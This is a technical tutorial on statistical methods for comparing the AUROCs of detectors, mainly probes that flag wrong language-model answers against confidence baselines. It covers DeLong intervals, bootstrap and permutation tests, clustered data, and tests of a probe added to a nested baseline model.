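When a paper gives one interval for the probe and another for the baseline, it is tempting to check whether they overlap. Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and the baseline 0.76, each with a standard error of 0.02. The separate intervals are 0.761 to 0.839 and 0.721 to 0.799, which overlap. But if the two estimates have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference is

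$$\sqrt{0.02^2+0.02^2-2(0.7)(0.02)(0.02)}=0.0155$$

The paired interval runs from 0.010 to 0.070, and the p-value is 0.01. The probe is better, even though the intervals overlap.

In this example, the difference must reach 0.078 before the separate intervals stop overlapping. It must reach 0.055 to be significant in a test that treats the detectors as independent, and 0.030 in the paired test. According to MedCalc's software manual *Comparison of ROC Curves*, wrongly assuming independence can hide a real advantage. Checking for overlap is even more likely to hide one. But if the separate intervals do not overlap, the paired interval also excludes zero, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors.

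Some readers instead check whether the baseline's AUROC lies outside the probe's interval. This shortcut can err in the opposite direction because it ignores the baseline's sampling error. If two detectors are equally good and their AUROC estimates are equally precise, readers will wrongly find a difference about 17% of the time when the estimates are uncorrelated. The rate is the intended 5% only when the correlation is 0.5.

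A reader cannot calculate the paired interval from the two separate intervals, because they do not include the correlation between the two AUROC estimates. A paper has to report the paired interval or publish the scores for each example.

### Small samples

With few examples in the rarer class, both the estimate and its standard error can depend on a single answer. In the nine-answer example, the second wrong answer has a placement value of 1 under the probe and 0.4 under the uncertainty score. If the sample had not included that answer, the AUROC difference would be −0.07 instead of +0.10, so the uncertainty score would appear better than the probe. The standard error would be 0.094 instead of 0.184, so the estimate would also look about twice as precise.

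The multiplier 1.96 adds to the problem because it is meant for a standard error that is known exactly. With only a handful of wrong answers, the standard error is a rough estimate, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side tends to be too narrow.

Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, measured how much this matters for a single AUROC. They simulated 10,000 datasets for each setting, with normally distributed scores and half the examples in each class, and counted how often DeLong's 95% interval contained the true AUROC.

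| Total examples | True AUROC about 0.76 | True AUROC about 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.3% | 79.1% |
| 200 | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| 2,000 | 95.1% | 95.0% |

Ten examples of each class are clearly too few, especially for a good detector. At 100 of each, the shortfall is small.

The interval for a difference can be more reliable than the interval for a single AUROC. An estimate near 1 has a skewed distribution because it can fall much further than it can rise. When two detectors are equally good, the skew largely cancels in the difference. Chen and colleagues simulated equally good detectors and counted how often the paired test gave a false positive at the 5% level. The rate stayed between 4.4% and 5.4% with class sizes of 50 and 50, 50 and 100, and 100 and 200. These results support using the test with 50 examples in the rarer class, but they do not show that it works with 10 or 20, or when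 wrong answers make up only a few percent of the total.

An interval with an accurate error rate can still be too wide to be useful. If the variance of the differences is 0.10, 50 examples of each class give a standard error of 0.063, so the interval extends 0.12 on each side of the estimate.

### AUROCs near 1

If a detector scores every wrong answer above every right one, all its placement values equal 1. Because they do not vary, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and DeLong's interval has zero width regardless of the size of the test set.

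A perfect AUROC on a small test set is weak evidence of perfect separation in the wider population. Suppose all 20 wrong answers in the test set score above the highest-scoring right answer. If 14% of wrong answers in the wider population scored below that score, a sample of 20 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

If the probe has an AUROC of 1, it adds nothing to the variance of the difference, so the standard error of the difference equals the baseline's standard error. If both detectors have an AUROC of 1, the difference and its standard error are both zero, and $z$ is undefined. The same happens if the two detectors rank all the examples identically, whatever their shared AUROC.

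### Transformed intervals

An ordinary interval can also extend above 1, the largest possible AUROC. For the probe in the nine-answer example, with an AUROC of 0.85 and a standard error of 0.138, it runs from 0.58 to 1.12. The usual fix is to compute the interval on the logit scale, $\log\frac{A}{1-A}$, which has no upper or lower limit. On that scale the estimate is 1.73, and the standard error is $0.138/(0.85\times0.15)=1.09$. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives 0.40 to 0.98. This interval extends further below the estimate than above it, as it should for a high AUROC.

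The logit interval improves coverage in small samples. Kottas and colleagues simulated samples of 40 examples with a true AUROC of 0.9. The ordinary interval contained the true value 89% of the time, while the logit interval's coverage was at most slightly above 95%. The logit interval is undefined when the measured AUROC is 1, which happened in 14 of 10,000 runs.

For a difference $\Delta$ between two AUROCs, Shu and Zou use the related transformation

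$$T=\log\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta},\qquad \text{SE}(T)=\frac{2\,\text{SE}(\Delta)}{1-\Delta^2}$$

which keeps the interval between −1 and 1. They simulated a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 against one with 0.7. Coverage was between 94% and 95.5% in every setting, including one with only 20 examples in the smaller class and 40 in the larger. They never made one class more than twice the size of the other.

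This transformation has little effect on gains as small as those most probe studies report, because it is almost a straight line near zero. In the nine-answer example, it gives an interval of −0.26 to 0.43 instead of −0.26 to 0.46. For the physics probe, whose difference is 0.033, it moves each end by at most about 0.001. The transformation cannot correct a poor standard error. If a probe separates a small test set perfectly, $T$ is still defined as long as the baseline is imperfect, but its standard error leaves out the probe's sampling error.

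Yue (2011), in a master's thesis, adapted a different repair called variance estimates recovery. It builds the interval for the difference from the separate limits for each AUROC, which can come from the logit scale. Let $a$ be the distance from the probe's AUROC down to its lower limit, $b$ the distance from the baseline's AUROC up to its upper limit, and $r$ the correlation between the two estimates. The lower end of the interval is then

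$$\hat\Delta-\sqrt{a^2+b^2-2rab}$$

and the upper end uses the opposite limits. With logit limits and the nine-answer example's correlation of 0.39, the interval runs from −0.31 to 0.52. This is wider than the ordinary interval because it carries over the lopsidedness of the separate ones. It uses the separate limits but still requires the correlation, so it does not rescue a comparison whose authors published only the separate intervals.

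### Fixed detectors and independent examples

Chen and colleagues stress that DeLong's method assumes both models are fixed before testing on held-out data. Retraining the probe on a new set of labels would change its weights and AUROC, and the interval does not account for that variation.

The omitted variation between training sets can be large. Kampf and colleagues simulated a logistic regression with 100 inputs, trained on 800 examples and tested on 200. DeLong's interval contained the fitted model's true AUROC about 95% of the time. It contained the AUROC of the ideal model, which has the correct weights, only 68% of the time, rising to 90% with ten times as much data for both training and testing. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 inputs, compared with 100 in the simulation. A DeLong interval can therefore support the claim that one trained probe beats output confidence on a certain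 kind of question. To claim that probes trained this way generally beat it, researchers also have to measure how much the result varies between training sets.

The formula also assumes that the test examples are independent, so the interval can be too narrow when several examples are answers to the same question. Scores from cross-validation, in which each example takes a turn in the test set, cause a similar problem. In simulations by Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026, *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*), DeLong's test on such scores gave a false positive 21% of the time after one round of cross-validation and 77% after thirty. Comparing a baseline with the same baseline plus a probe raises separate problems, even when the examples are independent.

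### Computing the interval quickly

Comparing every wrong answer with every right one takes 100 million comparisons per detector if there are 10,000 of each. Sun and Xu (2014) gave a faster algorithm that finds the same placement values by sorting, and *ROC Analysis Tool Based on DeLong's Method* (2015) provides software for it. The algorithm ranks each wrong answer twice, once among all the answers and once among the wrong ones. The difference between the two ranks is the number of right answers that score below it. In the nine-answer example, the probe's score of 0.6 ranks sixth from the bottom overall and second among the wrong answers, so four right answers score below it. Dividing by the five right answers gives the placement value of 0.8. Tied scores share the average of their ranks, so ties still count as half.

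Sorting $N$ examples takes time roughly proportional to $N\log N$, so doubling the test set slightly more than doubles the work instead of quadrupling it. *Linearithmic and unbiased implementation of DeLong's algorithm* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that is similarly fast and also removes the small bias in the variance estimate. A single test is quick with any of these methods unless the dataset is very large. Speed matters more when researchers repeat the test thousands of times on simulated data, as Grolleau and colleagues do to estimate a planned study's power.

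## Bootstrap and permutation tests, and examples that are not independent

DeLong's formula covers only the AUROC and assumes that the test examples are independent. Resampling methods need no formula, so the same few lines of code can compute an interval for the difference in AUROC or in catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. A small change to the code adapts it to examples that come in groups.

### The paired bootstrap

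Researchers usually have only one test set, so the bootstrap draws imitation test sets from it to estimate how much the result would vary:

1. From a test set of $N$ examples, draw $N$ at random with replacement, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all. Keep each example's label and both of its scores together.
2. Compute the probe's AUROC and the baseline's AUROC on this resample, and record the difference.
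3. Repeat about 10,000 times.
4. Sort the recorded differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Both detectors stay fixed throughout. Like DeLong's interval, this one leaves out the variation that would come from retraining the probe.

Mishra and colleagues used 10,000 resamples to get their interval of −0.074 to +0.141 for the physics probe. If they repeated the procedure with new random draws, each end would typically move by about 0.0015, compared with about 0.005 if they used 1,000 resamples. Extra resamples make the interval more repeatable but add no information about the detectors.

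The nine-answer example from the previous section is small enough to work out the bootstrap interval exactly. If every resample has four wrong answers and five right ones, there are $4^4\times5^5=800{,}000$ equally likely draws, and the interval runs from −0.20 to 0.50, compared with −0.26 to 0.46 from DeLong's method. A single answer has a large effect here too, because 32% of the resamples omit the second wrong answer, and the probe beats output confidence in none of them.

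### Stratified resamples and corrected percentiles

Plain resampling lets the number of wrong answers vary. If a test set has 3 wrong answers among 100, about 5% of plain resamples contain no wrong answers and therefore have no AUROC. Stratified resampling avoids this by resampling the wrong and right answers separately, which keeps the number of each fixed. The software package *pROC* stratifies by default. It computes $z$ using the standard deviation of 2,000 resampled differences in AUROC as the standard error.

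Stratified resampling suits a test set built to have a fixed number of answers in each class, such as 500. Plain resampling better matches a test set made by labeling 1,000 random answers and accepting whatever class balance results. The choice rarely matters when each class has at least 50 examples.

The percentile interval can be off-centre if the resampled differences tend to fall on one side of the original estimate. A bias-corrected interval shifts the percentiles to compensate. If 54% of the resampled differences lie below the estimate, the corrected 95% interval runs from the 3.9th percentile to the 98.5th. The BCa version also allows for a standard error that changes with the true value. These corrections help most with a single AUROC near 1. For the difference between two similar detectors, the corrected and uncorrected intervals nearly coincide. In a very small sample, the correction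 is a rough estimate and can't make the interval reliable.

### Agreement with DeLong

The bootstrap and DeLong's method usually agree because they estimate nearly the same quantity. In the nine-answer example, the stratified bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.172 and DeLong's formula gives 0.184. They differ because the bootstrap divides by the number of answers instead of that number minus one, and because it includes the small third term that DeLong's method drops. Both differences shrink as the test set grows. *Multiple Score Comparison*, which compared prognostic scores for chronic lung disease, also found bootstrap variances consistent with the analytic formula. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a protocol with the paired bootstrap as the main analysis and DeLong's test as a check.

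Agreement between the bootstrap and DeLong intervals mostly shows that the code is right. The two methods share their assumptions, so they fail in the same cases. If both detectors separate a small test set perfectly, every resample gives a difference of zero, and both intervals have zero width. Both are also too narrow if the analysis ignores that examples are related. If the intervals clearly disagree, it is usually because a few answers dominate the result, in which case neither interval is reliable.

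### The share of resamples in which the probe leads

Mishra and colleagues report that the physics probe had the higher AUROC in 72% of resamples. All the resamples come from the same 135 families, so if the probe happens to do better on those families, it will also do better in most of the resamples. The 72% is therefore not the probability that the probe is better.

When the resampled differences follow a bell curve and the estimate favours the probe, the share of resamples in which the probe leads is about one minus half the two-sided p-value. Here the p-value is about 0.55, and $1-0.55/2$ is 0.725. The 72% share therefore carries the same information as the p-value, although it sounds more favourable to the probe. If the detectors were equally good, about 28% of studies would still show the probe leading in at least 72% of resamples, and another 28% would show the same for the baseline.

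A real probability that the probe is better requires a prior, which states how plausible each difference was before the study. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain that when comparing language models, standard confidence intervals treat the true difference as fixed, so only a Bayesian analysis can give it a probability. Suppose a researcher expected the difference to be centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.03. Combining that prior with the estimate of 0.033 and its standard error of 0.055 gives a 61% probability that the probe is better. A prior that treats all differences as equally plausible, including a lead of 0.40, brings the figure back to about 72%.

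### The paired permutation test

A permutation test computes how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if the two detectors were interchangeable. The researcher first converts each detector's scores to ranks, from 1 for the least suspicious answer to $N$ for the most. Ranking leaves both AUROCs unchanged and puts the detectors on a common scale. (Swapping a probe score of 0.8 with a log-probability of −0.34 would be meaningless.)

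Then comes a coin toss for each example. On heads, the two detectors exchange their ranks for that example; on tails, they keep them. The researcher recomputes the AUROC difference and repeats the whole procedure about 10,000 times. If $c$ of $B$ permutations give a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+c}{B+1}$$

The added ones account for the observed arrangement, which is one of the possible outcomes. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* recommends such swaps for comparing two models on small samples and notes that they work for the AUROC.

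Nine answers allow 512 patterns of swaps. In the earlier example, 368 of them give a difference of at least 0.10 in either direction, so $p=0.72$. DeLong's test gave $p=0.59$.

The permutation test's null hypothesis is that the two detectors are interchangeable, which requires them to have the same ROC curve and not just the same AUROC. Suppose two detectors both have an AUROC of 0.75 and normally distributed scores. The first detector's scores are equally spread out for right and wrong answers, while the second's are twice as spread out for wrong answers. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the first catches 37% of wrong answers and the second catches 55%. At a 50% rate, the first catches 83% and the second 77%. The null hypothesis is therefore false even though the AUROCs are equal, so the test's 5% error rate is no longer guaranteed.

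Bandos, Rockette and Gur (2005), in *A permutation test sensitive to differences in areas for comparing ROC curves*, describe their rank-swapping test as formally a test of equal curves that is sensitive to AUROC differences. In their simulations of small diagnostic-imaging studies, it had more power than the conventional test. *A modified sign test for comparing paired ROC curves* presents a test that shuffles the labels within each detector instead of swapping scores between detectors. This test does not require the detectors' scores to be on a common scale, keeps its error rate when the AUROCs are equal but the curves differ, and has the same power as the test by Bandos and colleagues.

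A permutation test that swaps the two detectors' scores assumes under its null hypothesis that the detectors are interchangeable. Detectors whose AUROCs differ by 0.05 are not interchangeable, so the test can't show that a gain exceeds that margin. Showing this requires a confidence interval for the difference in AUROC.

### Examples that come in clusters

Four sampled answers to one question form a cluster, as do the steps of one agent's trajectory or ten paraphrases of one prompt. A probe that misjudges one of the four answers will often misjudge the other three for the same reason, so the four together carry less information than answers to four different questions.

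Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide for people who test language models, measured how much this matters for average scores. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models with and without an allowance for clusters:

| Benchmark | Cluster | Questions | Clusters | Clustered standard error ÷ ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions on one passage | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
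| MGSM | Translations of one problem | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions on one passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

On DROP, the ordinary interval would be about a third as wide as it should be. Miller also warns against pooling several sampled answers to each question as if they were independent, and data for testing a probe usually has several answers per question.

### The design effect

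The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the correlation between two examples from the same cluster. Suppose that every cluster has $k$ examples and each example's value has variance $\sigma^2$. The sum over one cluster has $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\text{ICC}\times\sigma^2$, so its variance is

$$k\sigma^2\left[1+(k-1)\,\text{ICC}\right]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the variance to what it would be with the same number of independent examples. With four answers per question and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is $1+3\times0.5=2.5$. A test set of 735 answers is then about as informative as $735/2.5=294$ independent ones, and the standard error is 1.58 times what it would be if all 735 were independent.

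More answers to the same questions add little. Going from four to eight answers per question raises the effective sample size from 294 to 327, while doubling the number of questions raises it to 588. At an ICC of 0.5, the effective sample size can't exceed twice the number of questions, however many answers each question has.

The same formula can estimate the ICC from the ratio between standard errors. For MGSM, which has ten versions of each problem, a ratio of 1.88 means a design effect of 1.88², or about 3.5, which implies an ICC of about 0.28.

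*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the formula on real evaluation results from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each maths problem from a template. The standard deviation of a small model's accuracy between draws was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and rose to 9.2 with ten variants from each of ten templates. On problems not used to estimate the ICC, the standard deviation grew by a factor of 3.52, while the formula predicted 2.77. Nearly all the gap arose because the samples from 100 templates used up much of the available pool, so accuracy varied unusually little between them. A version of the formula that allows for this predicted 3.49.

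### Why the AUROC behaves differently

The design effect is exact for a mean when the clusters are the same size, but only approximate for the AUROC, because an answer's effect on the AUROC depends on its label. Suppose something about a question raises the probe's scores for all its answers. Higher scores for wrong answers raise the AUROC, while higher scores for right answers lower it. The effects of the individual answers partly cancel if the question has both right and wrong answers, but add up if all of them are wrong.

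In *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023) simulated a blood test on 100 pigs, with six samples per pig and an ICC of 0.45. In one version, each pig was infected in either all six samples or none. In the other, each infected pig had one sample from before infection and five from after. The table compares an ordinary bootstrap with one that resamples whole pigs. Its first row comes from the squared ratio of the two interval widths.

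| | Same status in all samples | Status changes in infected pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in variance (the formula gives 3.2) | 2.8 to 3.0 times | 2.1 to 2.2 times |
| Coverage, resampling single samples | 74–75% | 81–82% |
| Coverage, resampling whole pigs | 94–95% | 94% |

*Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* (Bay, Glynn and colleagues, 2023) tested the opposite extreme, with labels assigned at random within clusters. Two scores from the same person had a correlation of 0.8, but DeLong's ordinary interval still had 93.8% coverage, about the same as a clustered version. Clustering therefore does the most harm when both scores and labels are correlated within clusters. This is often the case in language-model data, because answers to the same question tend to be mostly right or mostly wrong, depending on its difficulty.

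For a paired comparison, the formula needs the ICC of the differences in placement value between the two detectors. A question that causes equal errors in the probe and the baseline does not affect the comparison, so the ICC of the raw scores, or of correctness, can be far from the correct value.

### Resampling and swapping whole clusters

A bootstrap for clustered data draws whole questions with replacement and keeps every answer to each question drawn. Pang and colleagues also tried resampling the answers within each drawn cluster, but this made the intervals wider than necessary, with coverage of about 99% when clustering had little effect. Resampling only whole clusters is therefore preferable. Stratifying by class is not straightforward with clustered data, because one question can have both right and wrong answers.

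The permutation test must swap either all of a cluster's examples or none, using one coin toss per cluster. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) do this in their tool-error study, *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*. The number of clusters limits how small the p-value can be. Five clusters allow only 32 patterns of swaps, and each pattern and its reverse give differences of the same size, so a two-sided p-value can't go below 2/32, or about 0.06.

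DeLong's formula also has a clustered version, which Obuchowski published in 1997. In the previous section, $D_i$ and $E_j$ were the differences in placement value for the $m$ wrong answers and the $n$ right ones, and $\hat\Delta$ was the AUROC difference. Add up the contributions from all the answers in cluster $c$:

$$Z_c=\frac1m\sum_{i\in c}(D_i-\hat\Delta)+\frac1n\sum_{j\in c}(E_j-\hat\Delta)$$

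With $C$ clusters, the standard error is then approximately

$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}\sum_{c=1}^{C}Z_c^2}$$

Obuchowski applies the small-sample correction separately to the wrong answers, the right answers and the products of the two. If every answer is its own cluster, Obuchowski's version reduces to DeLong's formula.

Adding the contributions from each question before squaring accounts for the dependence. In the nine-answer example, the second wrong answer contributes $(0.60-0.10)/4=0.125$, and the second and fourth right answers contribute 0.03 each. These three answers add 0.017 to the sum of squares if they belong to different questions, but $0.185^2=0.034$, about twice as much, if they belong to the same one. The third wrong answer contributes −0.075, so if it shared a question with the second wrong answer, the two would largely cancel and the standard error would shrink.

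*ROC analysis of clustered data with R* documents software for this method. Its example compares two readers who each assessed scans of 65 arteries in 36 patients. Their AUROCs differ by 0.0014, with a clustered standard error of 0.0066.

### Small samples and few clusters

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages because the central limit theorem supplies a standard error. The theorem says that the average of many independent values roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues object that many evaluations are too small to rely on it. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval for a model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Percentile bootstrap intervals also contained the true value too rarely, as did intervals based on clustered standard errors on small clustered datasets. Bayesian intervals contained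 it about as often as they should.

These results are a good reason to distrust small-sample intervals, but they do not provide a replacement interval for the AUROC, because the Bayesian models describe right and wrong answers, not the ranking of scores. The usual interval for accuracy also shrinks toward zero width near 0% and 100%. Small samples are less of a problem for the AUROC difference between two similar detectors. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, DeLong's test remained reliable with 50 examples in the rarer class.

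Having few clusters is a worse problem than having few examples. In Qiu's study, which kept the total at 100 problems, resampling whole templates gave 97% coverage with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. Qiu also drew 40 programming tasks at a time from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software repositories. Coverage was 53% when the drawn tasks came from two repositories, and zero when they came from one, because every resample was then identical.

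One remedy is to estimate the ICC from earlier data with more clusters and multiply the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. This brought Qiu's coverage to between 93% and 98% for average accuracy, but only to 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10 for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The AUROC is also not a simple average, so an ICC from earlier data needs checking before use.

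### Choosing a method

The choice depends on how many independent units contain the rarer class. If the examples are independent, this is the number of examples in that class. If they are clustered, it is the number of clusters with at least one such example, so 400 wrong answers from 15 questions count as 15. The cut-offs below are rough judgements based on the simulations above, and they assume a probe trained on separate data. Scores from cross-validation need other methods.

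| Units containing the rarer class | Independent examples | Clustered examples |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | DeLong interval, with a stratified bootstrap as a check | Clustered DeLong interval or cluster bootstrap |
| 20 to 49 | Stratified bootstrap interval, probably a little too narrow, and a permutation test | Cluster bootstrap interval, with the same caution, and a permutation test that swaps whole clusters |
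| Fewer than 20 | Permutation test only; the size of the gain is unresolved | Permutation test that swaps whole clusters; collect more clusters before giving an interval |

For measures other than the AUROC, such as the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, the bootstrap replaces DeLong's method in the top row.

If all the examples in a cluster share a label, averaging their scores gives one independent example per cluster. Mishra and colleagues averaged scores over each family of four versions of the same physics problem, which left 65 families in the rarer class and put the study in the top row. But 71% of the families share a group of related templates with at least one other family. Resampling these larger groups instead of single families could give a wider interval than the one reported.

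## Testing a probe added to the baseline, and scores from cross-validation

The lift is the rise in AUROC when the probe's score is added to the baseline. Measuring it requires fitting a classifier that combines the two scores. DeLong's test is invalid if the same examples are used both to fit that classifier and to test it. Small studies that use cross-validation have a related problem, because each example is also used to train probes that score other examples.

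### Nested models

The usual way to combine two scores is logistic regression. Let $B$ be the baseline's score, $P$ the probe's score and $p$ the chance that an answer is wrong. One model predicts errors from the baseline alone, and the other from both scores:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1B\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1B+\beta_2P$$

These models are nested, meaning the larger one contains every input of the smaller. If the probe adds nothing to the baseline, the true value of $\beta_2$ is zero.

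A researcher can test $\beta_2$ directly, or compute the AUROC of each model's predictions and apply DeLong's test to the difference. Medical researchers often did both on the same patients and got contradictory answers. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* cites a study that added body mass index to a model for high-grade prostate cancer. The new coefficient had a p-value of 0.001, but the rise in AUROC from 0.718 to 0.725 had a p-value of 0.6.

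The paper's simulations show which test was at fault. Each of the 2,000 simulated datasets had 500 patients, half with the disease, and two normally distributed markers per patient. In the results below, the markers are independent and the established one has an AUROC of 0.584. The true lifts come from the bell-curve formula given earlier.

| True lift | Likelihood-ratio test of $\beta_2$ significant | DeLong's test significant |
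|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.004 | 17.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.017 | 59.5% | 9.6% |
| 0.034 | 90.5% | 35.9% |

With no true lift, both tests should be significant 5% of the time. DeLong's test almost never gives a false positive, but it misses nearly two-thirds of the gains of 0.034. A larger sample does not raise the false-positive rate to 5%. Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011), in *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, ran similar simulations with 250 and 500 examples, and the rate was 0–1% at both sizes.

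### Why DeLong's test fails on nested models

If the probe adds nothing, the best weight for its score is zero, and the fitted weight will be slightly above or below zero. The AUROC peaks at a weight of zero, so a small error in the weight lowers it by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the error. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. The AUROC difference therefore shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples, much faster than DeLong's method assumes.

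The difference in AUROC also generally doesn't follow a normal distribution when the added input is useless. Heller, Seshan and colleagues (2017), in *Inference For The Difference In The Area Under The ROC Curve*, proved this for models whose weights maximise the AUROC. With one useless added input, the difference in a large sample follows a scaled chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a squared normal variable, so it is concentrated near zero and never negative. Michael, in *Inference on the Difference of AUCs Based on Fitted Values*, derives the distribution for other ways of fitting the weights, including logistic regression, and finds that it is generally not normal either.

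Seshan and colleagues simulated 5,000 datasets of 500 examples in which the second marker was useless. DeLong's $z$ should then average 0 with a variance of 1, but it averaged 0.35 with a variance of 0.23. A $z$ of 1.96 would therefore be more than three observed standard deviations above the observed average.

They attribute the raised average to the sign of the fitted weight. If a useless marker happens to be negatively associated with the outcome in the sample, the regression gives it a negative weight, so adding it still usually raises the AUROC. As a result, $z$ was negative in only about 20% of the datasets instead of half. The variance is low because all the scores depend on the same fitted weights and so are not independent across examples.

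Seshan and colleagues also built a permutation test. It splits the new marker into the part that the baseline's inputs predict and a remainder, shuffles the remainder among the examples, and refits both models. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of $z$ when the marker adds nothing. The test brought the false positive rate back to 4–6%. In one setting with 500 examples, its power was 88%, compared with 39% for DeLong's test and 91% for a direct test of $\beta_2$. They recommend the direct test because it is simpler and at least as powerful.

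Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012), in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*, reached the same diagnosis but reported no such problem when neither model contains the other. Seshan and colleagues did find one when they added two different markers separately to the same baseline and compared the two resulting models. DeLong's test gave essentially no false positives when both markers were useless, and a roughly correct false-positive rate of 3–6% when both were moderately informative. The same caution applies to a study that adds probes from two different layers to output confidence and compares the combinations on the data used to fit them.

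### Fitting on one sample and testing on another

Chen and colleagues replied in 2013 that the simulations had misused DeLong's test, which is meant for fixed models and a separate test set. All sides agree that the test is wrong for models fitted and compared on the same data, but they disagree about whether a separate test set is enough to make it valid.

Seshan and colleagues say that it is not. They fitted both models on one sample and compared them on another, where the larger model differed only by including a useless second marker. When the first marker was informative, DeLong's test was significant in 6–9% of datasets if the training and test samples had 250 or 500 examples each, and in 2–3% if the training sample had 10,000. They also object that the hypothesis of equal AUROCs is false even though the second marker has no information. Training gives that marker a small nonzero weight,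 which only adds noise on new data, so the larger model has a lower true AUROC than the smaller one.

The loss is usually small. The baseline in these simulations has an AUROC of 0.584, and adding a typical useless marker fitted on 250 examples would lower it by about 0.006. For a baseline at 0.75, a more realistic value for output confidence, the loss is about 0.002.

Each position is right for a different question. Chen and colleagues distinguish the AUROC of a model as trained from the ideal AUROC it would reach with unlimited training data. A team deciding whether to deploy a particular combination needs to know how the model performs as trained, so it should use DeLong's interval for the gain in AUROC over the baseline on held-out data. If that interval includes zero, the probe might still carry information that the combination fails to use because the probe's weight was poorly estimated.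 Testing $\beta_2$ is the better way to check for that information.

### Likelihood-ratio and Wald tests

The likelihood-ratio test measures how much better the larger model fits. A model's log-likelihood $\ell$ is the sum, over all examples, of the log of the probability that it gives to the true label. This equals the cross-entropy times the number of examples, with the sign flipped. The test statistic is

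$$LR=2\,(\ell_{B+P}-\ell_B)$$

If the probe adds nothing and the sample is reasonably large, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. Suppose adding the probe's score lowers the cross-entropy on 500 answers from 0.5000 to 0.4938. The log-likelihood rises from −250.0 to −246.9, so $LR$ is 6.2 and the p-value is 0.013.

The Wald test divides the fitted $\beta_2$ by its standard error and compares the result with the normal distribution. A weight of 0.31 with a standard error of 0.125 gives 2.48, and again $p=0.013$. The Wald and likelihood-ratio tests nearly always agree in large samples. If several answers share a question, the ordinary likelihood-ratio test is invalid, but the Wald test is still valid if the standard error is clustered by question and there are enough questions.

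Both tests give too many false positives when the sample is small and the models have many inputs. Chen and colleagues simulated the addition of one useless marker to 15 existing ones:

| Positive and negative examples | Likelihood-ratio test | Wald test |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 60 | 10.3% | 7.8% |
| 60 and 120 | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| 480 and 480 | 5.5% | 5.4% |

The F test, an alternative, stayed between 4.8% and 5.2% throughout, but it requires normally distributed inputs. A baseline with two or three inputs causes fewer problems than one with 15.

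A probe can also pass these tests because the baseline model fits poorly. Suppose the error rate is flat for confident answers and climbs steeply below a certain log-probability. The logistic regression above fits this pattern badly because it assumes a straight-line relation between the log-probability and the log odds of an error. A probe that only tracks output confidence could then get a significant weight by compensating for the poor fit. Adding a squared term or a flexible curve for the baseline, both in the model with the probe and in the one without it, guards against this.

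Testing $\beta_2$ can take little data. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, adding an informative sixteenth marker raised the ideal AUROC from 0.841 to 0.861, and the likelihood-ratio test detected the marker's effect 86% of the time with 60 positive and 120 negative examples. But a significant result does not show that the gain is large enough to matter.

### Measuring the size of the lift

Demler and colleagues recommend testing the new input's weight first and, if it is significant, reporting a confidence interval for the lift, which can be calculated with DeLong's approach. The interval works for large lifts. For small lifts, Heller and colleagues found that the ordinary interval is too narrow when the same data are used for both fitting and comparison. The estimated lift and its standard error rise and fall together, so samples that underestimate the lift also make the estimate look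 too precise.

Their remedy is to compute the interval for the square root of the lift and then square its ends. If $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated lift and SE its standard error, the 95% interval runs between

$$\left(\sqrt{\hat\Delta}-\frac{1.96\,\text{SE}}{2\sqrt{\hat\Delta}}\right)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\left(\sqrt{\hat\Delta}+\frac{1.96\,\text{SE}}{2\sqrt{\hat\Delta}}\right)^2$$

If the lower expression is negative before squaring, the lower end is zero. They tested both intervals on 5,000 simulated datasets of 500 examples. For uncorrelated inputs and a baseline AUROC of 0.70, coverage was:

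| True lift | Ordinary interval | Square-root interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 87.7% | 96.3% |
| 0.005 | 86.0% | 95.5% |
| 0.01 | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| 0.02 | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 93.8% |

Heller and colleagues applied the method to 206 patients with growths in the pancreas. Adding recent weight loss to three established signs of high risk raised the AUROC from 0.794 to 0.813. The Wald test gave a p-value of 0.006, so weight loss adds information. The square-root interval for the lift of 0.019 runs from 0.0008 to 0.052. This implies a standard error of about 0.014, which would give an ordinary interval from about −0.009 to 0.047. With a margin of 0.02, the lift would be unresolved even though the Wald test is significant.

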